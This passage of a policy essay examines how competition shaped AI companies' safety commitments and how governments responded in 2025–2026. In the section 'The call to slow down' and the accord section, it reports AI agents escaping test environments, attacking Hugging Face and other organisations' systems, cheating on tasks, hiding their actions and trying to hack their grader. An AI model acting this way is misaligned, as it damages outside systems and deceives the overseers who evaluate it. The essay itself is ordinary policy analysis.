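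Deciding what the test should be is harder still. An inspector can confirm that a training run stayed below a cap, much as anyone could confirm that Ignalina had shut down, but this doesn't establish that the resulting model is safe. The FAA's approach partly avoids this problem, because its inspectors assess a country's aviation regulator and leave the regulator to assess the aircraft. Gatekeepers could already check whether a country has an AI authority with trained staff, legal powers and a system for reporting incidents, and many countries would fail. But passing would be weaker evidence of safety than it is in aviation, where regulators have learned from a century of crashes which procedures matter.

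The 737 MAX shows why other countries might want to run their own checks on American AI models instead of relying on Washington's. It also shows that disasters are usually what prompt such checks. Accidents and misuse of AI may warn governments early enough for them to refuse a particular system. Loss of control might not, and a government that waits for the equivalent of a second crash could act too late.

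Entry rules have mostly made the followers safer, and they could do the same for middle powers that want chips. The biggest difference with AI is that the most dangerous systems will probably come from the leading countries, which would be writing the rules. The biologists' pause lasted about seven months, longer than the American lead over China. They accepted it because the laboratories they were racing against had stopped too.

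## What happened to companies' safety commitments

The biologists of 1974 could stop because their rivals stopped too. AI companies have mostly made their safety commitments separately, and OpenAI and Anthropic also stated what they might do if a rival was less careful. These clauses are useful evidence of the effect of competition because the companies describe it in their own words.

### Clauses about rivals

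In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explained how it would keep its models below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't stay below those thresholds. The text makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead anyway. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has crossed them, which makes the promise easier to keep.

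Anthropic already had a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, made up of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put certain protections in place before releasing it, and to pause if the company couldn't do so. The first version, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close, and only in consultation with governments.

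In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote, writing that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become overall and press the US government to regulate it.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI also has to confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

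OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once someone else has released a dangerous system. This is true for any one company, but when several companies reason this way, the risks they add accumulate. In a hypothetical case, one careless release creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and five other companies each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could truthfully say that its own addition was small compared with the original 10%, but the total risk would be about 15%. The earlier decision rule has the same problem, because a state that uses it counts only the risk it adds.

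### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic published version 3 of its policy in February 2026 and removed the promise to pause. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, gives two reasons from inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

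Kaplan cites the race itself, while Karnofsky cites a problem with measurement. If finding a dangerous ability would force a company to stop while its rivals continued, the people running the tests have a strong reason not to find it. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The European officials in the table-top exercises had the same difficulty once their governments had paid for an AI company, which suggests that strict rules generally create this problem when they bind only one competitor.

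In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whose later middle-power plan is described above, predicted that companies would drop such policies once the policies became inconvenient, because investors and chip suppliers would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Gallagher agrees with Anthropic that its policy failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone", but draws the opposite conclusion, that an outside body should write minimum standards that bind every company. The model is American accounting, where an expert non-profit body sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it.

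Gallagher describes the old policy as a commitment to add safeguards or pause, but leaves out the October 2024 footnote, which already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards for roughly the reason Kaplan gave. Version 3 was therefore less of a break in principle than it looked, though it still mattered a good deal in practice. Anthropic no longer needs an exception to lower its safeguards, whereas under the old text it would have had to point to a particular rival and a particular threshold and admit what it was doing.

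| Commitment | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Bring the world close to catastrophe | Loosen its rules, in consultation with governments |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No exception for rivals | No exception for rivals |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its safeguards, admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
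| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards openly, while staying more careful than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing in particular | Continue, unless it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

The last row shows what remains of the pause commitment. Anthropic still says it would delay development if it judged both that it was in the lead and that the danger of catastrophe was significant. Its model had the top score on Raschka's index in December 2026, so the clause may be more likely to apply than it sounds, but Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions are met. Version 3 also commits Anthropic to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, and it separates what the company will do alone from the more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

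### Releases that tested the rules

A company can also keep its wording and stretch it. Gallagher describes three cases.

- **OpenAI** released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity ability, and under the Preparedness Framework that rating should have triggered protections against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI's safety report conceded, on page 29, that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company's defence was that the wording was ambiguous and covered only models that could also work by themselves for long periods, an ability it has no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the same passage and found no ambiguity.
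- **Google** updated its Deep Think system on 12 February 2026. The score on a reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, was 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied, and later added that the company had done further tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along.
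- **xAI** wrote in August 2025 that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. Grok 4.1 Thinking came later and scored 49%. (Gallagher calls the 49% an honesty rate, but only a dishonesty rate would fall below the limit.)

xAI's case is the clearest, because there the company had set a number. The other two depend on how one reads a sentence. In Gallagher's account, none of the three companies said that a rival had forced its hand. They argued about what their own rules meant, and nobody outside had the authority to settle the argument before the model went on sale. The Midas Project also looks for violations, so its list can't show how many releases followed the rules.

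Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that finds security flaws unusually quickly, because of safety concerns. This is better evidence than any policy text that a company will sometimes give up sales for safety. The US government forced the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026, mentioned earlier, so that delay shows Washington's power but very little about what Anthropic would have done on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that officials then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security.

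### Did competition cause the changes?

Kaplan's remark is the most direct evidence that competitive pressure weakened companies' safety commitments. It isn't conclusive, because blaming rivals makes a company look better than admitting it wanted the revenue. Even people inside the company may find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

The law may also explain some of the changes. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic supported the bill. Just before the law took effect, the company published a second document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher calls significantly thinner. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which no court will enforce. A company with no competitors would have the same reason to do this,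 since its lawyers would still want to limit what a prosecutor could use. The maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, so the fear of bad publicity may have mattered more than the fine.

Companies will promise less when their promises are easier to enforce, unless someone else decides what the promises must contain. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to turn voluntary commitments into law.

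Anthropic could also have changed its mind for technical reasons. When it wrote the first version in 2023, it presumably expected to be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Tests have turned out to be less decisive, as Bengio and colleagues explain, and a rule that depends on clear results is hard to apply without them. Politics was unfavourable too. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when version 3 came out, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws without proposing any federal safety standards to replace them.

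We can't separate these causes, because that would require a frontier developer with the same laws, investors and technical problems but no rivals, and none exists. We can say only that one leading company dropped its promise to pause and cited its competitors, another reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to competitors, and a third broke its own numerical limit within a week of setting it.

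OpenAI may have hurried as well. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Rivalry is a plausible reason, but NASA's managers ignored warnings before the Apollo fire mainly because nothing had gone wrong yet.

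### The call to slow down

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they hid what they were doing. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had already shown their unease in July by signing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their central request was for the ability to slow down, since society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down.

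Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents would do as a group. Amodei feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

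Amodei also explained why he had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause. He said the models of the time were too weak to deceive anybody or act for long on their own, so researchers would have had little to study during the delay. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's model depends on a similar assumption.

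The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
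3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. In September, as in February, its position was that it would be more open than its rivals without waiting for them, but not slower than them. Based on the models, a company might choose this because openness would slow it down only a little, whereas slowing down alone would lose it part of the market and achieve far less than a common rule. The first step also helps with the other two, because evaluators inside the companies would make it harder to hide progress, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

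Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, all agreed with Amodei within about a day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin doubts that agreement will be enough. The commentary describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

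Both were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion, and AI stocks fell in the week of the essay. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. According to Basu, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Delaying the share sale might ease the pressure to please the stock market, but it doesn't slow the development of models.

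### Who gains from a slowdown?

Some people saw the call to slow down as a sales pitch. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) argued that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing, and wrote that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship "and functions like a moat", a barrier that keeps competitors out. Trent found the timing suspicious. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, had agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. The company had also just published a report on criminals and weapons researchers misusing its models.

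This concern has some merit. Amodei writes openly that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Bueno de Mesquita's warning about the motives of companies that ask for regulation applies here. But a proposal can serve a company's interests and still reduce the danger. The leading companies would probably never support a common rule that badly hurt their business.

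Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its form. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve narrows the lead by giving followers time to catch up. Expensive audits or licences widen it because they take up a larger share of a small company's income. A new multinational project would have good reason to welcome a limit on improvement and to worry about expensive audits or licences. The moat theory also doesn't explain very well why Musk agreed, if xAI is one of the companies that would have to catch up, although he gave up nothing by agreeing.

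In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing in general. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused. Keeping that liability counts against the theory that he wants only protection, because a rich, established company is the obvious one to sue.

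Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than the pause commitment the company had deleted nine months earlier, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. It is also much vaguer, with no threshold or test, and it appears in brackets in an essay by the chief executive.

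### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, between the publication of the two essays. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that it is President Trump's preferred name for the technology.

The main text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls that companies should set up:

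- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and should stop models from hacking into systems by accident.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes the same kind of check.
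- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The line about hacking came after incidents at OpenAI and two other companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own. A Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) found that 73% of Americans feared companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good.

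The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development and no penalty for breaking its terms, which Trump called morally binding. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility, according to Basu. OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent and persistent the same day.

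The accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who checks a company's work, but weaker on what the company must do when there is a problem. At Seoul, companies promised to stop if they couldn't keep a risk below their threshold. Under the accord, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems its auditors find, but no company promises to hold back a model in the meantime. Gan's analysis, described earlier, suggests that audits without a speed limit could even lead companies to go slightly faster.

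The government has followed up, but slowly. In early October, Trump named four officials to lead a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). By the middle of the month, it had started work and told companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Without legal powers, the task force would need another way to enforce that warning. It could turn to export controls, as the government did in June.

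In early December the companies and the task force agreed on the first dates, which appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
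| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

None of the deadlines had passed by the time of the announcement, so it is too early to know whether the companies will meet them. The deadlines are for hiring auditors, not for finishing an audit. The standards are also internal, so each company will again write the rules it is audited against. Gallagher had warned about this months before the accord, commenting that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its thinner legal framework because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to pass.

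The auditors in the accord assess whether a company's controls are working. The evaluators Amodei wants could see more, because they would have continuing access to the training process. Anthropic had started working with such evaluators by November. If other companies don't follow, the public will learn a lot from the arrangement about Anthropic but nothing about its rivals' progress, which Anthropic says it needs to know before it can slow down.

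### Can competition reward safety?

Competition may also push companies to be more careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When people choose Anthropic over another employer because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

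This is plausible, because good AI researchers are scarce and can choose where they work. The multinational AI memo discussed earlier relies on the same idea. But the only evidence of how strong this effect is comes from Amodei, who runs the company that benefits from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much candidates care about safety.

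Mowshowitz's larger objection is that the race to the top also speeds up the race to build more capable AI. Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, raising everyone to that level isn't worth bringing superintelligence closer. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do the right thing. Mowshowitz thinks it has done so only some of the time, and that in some cases it had less choice than it appeared to.

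The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It did this for the sake of safety and accepted a model that was less capable at hacking as a result.

The precaution makes particular sense for Moonshot because anyone can download its models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block it, but Moonshot can't do that once the weights are public, so it has to act before release. Someone with the right data could train the missing skills back in, though that takes more effort than typing a request.

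Moonshot kept its position despite the precaution, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Raschka's index in December. That suggests the trade-off between safety and performance is small. It is weaker evidence that safety attracts customers, because nothing shows that they chose the model for this reason. Moonshot may have been thinking of regulators in Beijing or of foreign companies nervous about Chinese software. The precaution was also an easy one to take. Probably few of Moonshot's customers wanted a model for hacking, whereas almost all of them would notice if the next model came out six months late.

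## What governments have asked for before taking part

Governments can be choosier than companies because they mostly lose only time by waiting, whereas a frontier developer that waits six months loses customers. If anyone refused to take part until someone had shown the technology was safe, we would expect it to be a government.

There was no clear public case in 2025 or 2026 of a government making safety a condition for joining frontier AI development. Governments did set conditions and turn things down. In February 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek withdrew its chatbot from South Korean app stores for about ten weeks at the request of the country's privacy regulator. But the regulator was worried about users' data, and using a finished chatbot gives people access to AI without involving their country in its development. Governments mostly asked for things other than safety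 before they built, funded or joined anything.

### The United States: keeping the lead

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order that had made developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. Three weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Unlike the United States, Britain complained that the text was vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough. This is one of the few times a government has held back partly because it thought a document gave too little weight to the dangers, though Britain withheld only its signature.

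The Trump administration has attached conditions to AI that are unrelated to whether a model might cause a disaster. In July 2025, it ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. The next month, it agreed to let Nvidia sell one type of chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles much of the AI diplomacy with Beijing, has been open about the motive. He sees China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk, Seth (2026) reported in June in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. In the earlier decision rule, this makes X, the loss from being left behind, enormous. Someone who took it literally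 would join almost any project, and a safety case would make no difference. Bessent probably doesn't take it quite literally, since he spent the autumn setting up a channel with China for AI emergencies.

### China: safety rules, but not America's

China has required approval before release for longer than any other major AI power. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a chatbot with the authorities before offering it to the public. Much of the assessment covers political content, so it is a safety condition mainly by the government's own definition of safety. This may be changing. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks Beijing shifted its focus in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes.

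In mid-September 2026, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks that use frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Amodei had warned about similar risks a few days earlier in the essay calling for slower progress. The timing was probably a coincidence, because the first two editions also came out in September. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

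None of this made Beijing willing to slow down. AI is one of the main development strategies in China's latest Five-Year Plan, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheap rent. On 14 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. He was answering a question about rivalry, so his reply doesn't rule out China accepting a limit on the speed of AI development on other terms.

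The state-run Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made the case against pacing at greater length, mostly through Chinese analysts. They had three objections:

- American companies don't behave as if they want to slow down. Anthropic had recently agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from one supplier, $45 billion from another and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra.
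- Tests and audits cost established companies relatively little and newcomers a lot. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders were turning a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers".
- Amodei wants China to accept limits on speed and also wants to keep American controls on chip exports to China.

The first objection is weaker than it looks because GPT-6 Astra came out before Amodei's essay, and a ten-year contract for computers is little evidence of how fast a company will develop AI next year. The second repeats the moat argument, which is a fair objection to audits but not to a cap on speed.

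The third is the hardest to answer. A cap would normally let the follower close the gap, but a follower without enough chips can't. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, quoted by The News International, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms after spending years narrowing the gap. Some analysts already regard the chip controls as a slowdown that one side has forced on the other. In Gan's calculations, a pause was hardest to sustain when the follower had as much computing power as the leader. Washington therefore has a reason to want China well behind before signing anything, which gives China a reason to refuse.

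Beijing's suspicion has support in Washington. Global Times quotes David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dismissing the proposal as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that benefit it. Sacks and Beijing both think the American companies are looking after themselves, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Beijing wants rules that American companies haven't written.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

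Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Many people had hoped for an AI agreement after the American companies called for a slowdown. Xi said in his opening remarks that AI should always stay "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

At the summit, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", at least in the American version, though the Chinese text still calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

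The channel would address the risk that a government mistakes an AI disaster for a rival's attack, as in RAND's cyberattack game. A quick call from Beijing might prevent that mistake if Washington believed it. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

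The incident channel between the United States and China doesn't slow either country's AI development, which may be why both could accept it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

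Trump went further the day after the summit, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He also said he and Xi hadn't spent much time on AI. A week later, just after the White House accord with American companies, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he still opposed joint work.

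Trump treats the lead as a reason not to cooperate, which is nearly the reverse of the argument that a healthy lead leaves room for caution. His position also conflicts with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the leader becomes willing to pause before the laggard does. In 2026 the laggard's president spoke in favor of safety cooperation, while Trump resisted it. One explanation is that Trump sees less danger, having called fears of extinction a hoax. Another is that a country that is behind gives up little by supporting common rules, since a rule that bound both sides would constrain the leader more.

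By November, Bessent expected the United States and China to share their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to a speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The purpose was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

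Accounts of the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, don't fully agree. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Washington had tightened its chip controls just beforehand. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions only Xi's call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version, and reports that Trump told the same summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. The next day, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI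 safety* (2026) reported Trump saying that both leaders wanted to cooperate on safety rules.

Trump's position may be more consistent than these reports suggest. The White House has accepted a hotline, an exchange of testing methods and talks between two governments. It has rejected anything that would slow American companies, open their work to China or involve an international body. If the guardrails exist, they are probably the kind of measure it has accepted. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

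### The June cut-off

Around the second week of June 2026, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The episode lasted three months at most, since Brookings described it as over on 8 September.

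American officials had thought these models sensitive enough to keep from every foreigner. An ally might reasonably have raised safety questions, such as what the officials had found and whether its own ministries and hospitals should be using such systems at all.

Brookings draws a lesson about dependence from the cut-off, which it lists alongside American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It warns that a country can keep its formal sovereignty while losing practical control of the systems it relies on. It suggests remedies including stockpiles of chips, software that can move between suppliers, and open-weight models to fall back on. Leicht's plan for a middle-power AI project, described earlier, is based on the same concern.

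These remedies could make safety harder to enforce. If a government keeps an open-weight model in reserve, no foreign supplier can switch it off, but for the same reason nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Washington may have meant to limit a security risk, but it gave other countries a reason to prefer such models.

### Joining anyway: Pax Silica and the G7

Think tanks drew lessons from the events of June faster than governments did. Later that month, the European Union joined the American-led Pax Silica, which already included Japan and South Korea, after France had at first objected. Brookings treats this as evidence that countries that have not built an alternative still side with Washington by default, even as they trust it less.

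Members of Pax Silica cooperate on minerals, chips, computing power, infrastructure and AI models. They use "secure" to mean that supplies will keep arriving, particularly if China tries to cut them off. Washington has considered adding exclusivity as a condition, in the draft State Department letter mentioned earlier. The draft is addressed to the 35 countries that signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June, a larger group than Pax Silica. The letter was probably a response to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both groups.

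The draft never names China, though, and Brookings thinks its wording could cover a collective effort by middle powers. If so, the wording might also cover a coalition that set stricter safety standards than the United States wanted. An entry rule would then make it harder for countries to make safety a condition of joining, because a country that insisted on safety with its neighbours could lose its place in the American supply chain.

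Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France in mid-June, within about a week of the Anthropic order. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the occasion to call for a US-led coalition to protect against AI risks. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

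This is the closest any of these governments came to joining something for the sake of safety. It is also odd, because Washington had just shown how abruptly it could act and had no interest in common safety rules. Carney may have thought a coalition without the United States would be useless, which is reasonable because American companies build most of the best models. The report is second-hand and doesn't mention any conditions Carney attached.

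### Canadian proposals

In the same week, AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa and discussed nearly the opposite idea. Their coalition of middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, would set guardrails for AI companies separately from both the United States and China. BetaKit attended under a rule that forbids naming most speakers.

Several of them seem to have drawn both lessons from June. Bengio, who opened the meeting by video, said countries such as Canada had a lot to lose if others used AI unsafely or maliciously, "or simply to dominate us economically". Another participant, back from California, said that researchers at leading AI companies did not consider the US government a reliable partner on safety and wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". This is weak evidence, because it is one anonymous person's summary of other people's private remarks.

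One policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the bargaining power. The adviser saw this as the reason to build a coalition. It would need members that frontier developers can't easily replace, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because of their chip industries. A coalition of countries that only buy AI could still set standards for its own market, as the EU has done.

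Nothing suggests that the Canadian government has adopted the idea. In a speech at Davos early in the year, Carney called on middle powers to work together, but one of the advisers in Ottawa thought little had followed. Even before Carney took office, Canada's spending favoured computing power over safety. A 2024 programme set aside C$2 billion for computing power and C$50 million for a national AI safety institute. The ratio of 40 to 1 exaggerates the difference in concern, because chips cost far more than researchers, but using the computers does not require the institute's approval. In June 2025 Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country should focus less on warnings and regulation and more on benefiting from the technology.

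### Japan and South Korea

South Korea required entrants in its competition to build a national AI model to develop their models independently. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, because its model used components from a Chinese one. The government cared enough about this condition to lose one of its strongest candidates over it.

South Korea also has a safety law, in force since the same month. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, although the government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Korean models at the time were far below that threshold. The law therefore mostly sets conditions for large foreign developers that want Korean customers, and does little to restrain the project the government is funding.

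Japan's 2025 AI law contains no penalties, and the government says it wants Japan to be the world's most AI-friendly country. The models from the state-backed Noetra are meant for places such as factories, hospitals and power systems, where an unreliable machine can injure people, so customers will insist on protection from accidents whether or not the government does. Brookings argues that Japan's best chance is in such areas, where buyers will pay more for reliability and for a supplier under a trusted legal system. Protection from accidents is therefore a selling point for Japan, but this gives the country no particular reason to worry about loss of control.

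### The European Union's timetable

The EU comes closest to having a safety condition for frontier AI, and it wrote the condition into law before it committed much money. Under its AI Act, companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe have had to meet transparency rules since August 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also protect the model from theft, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules. In serious cases it can order a model off the market.

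This rule sets conditions of entry for developers, whether American, Chinese or European. They don't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale for some time before anyone acted.

The parts of the law that Europe has delayed concern uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. These "high-risk" rules should have applied from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates:

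| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
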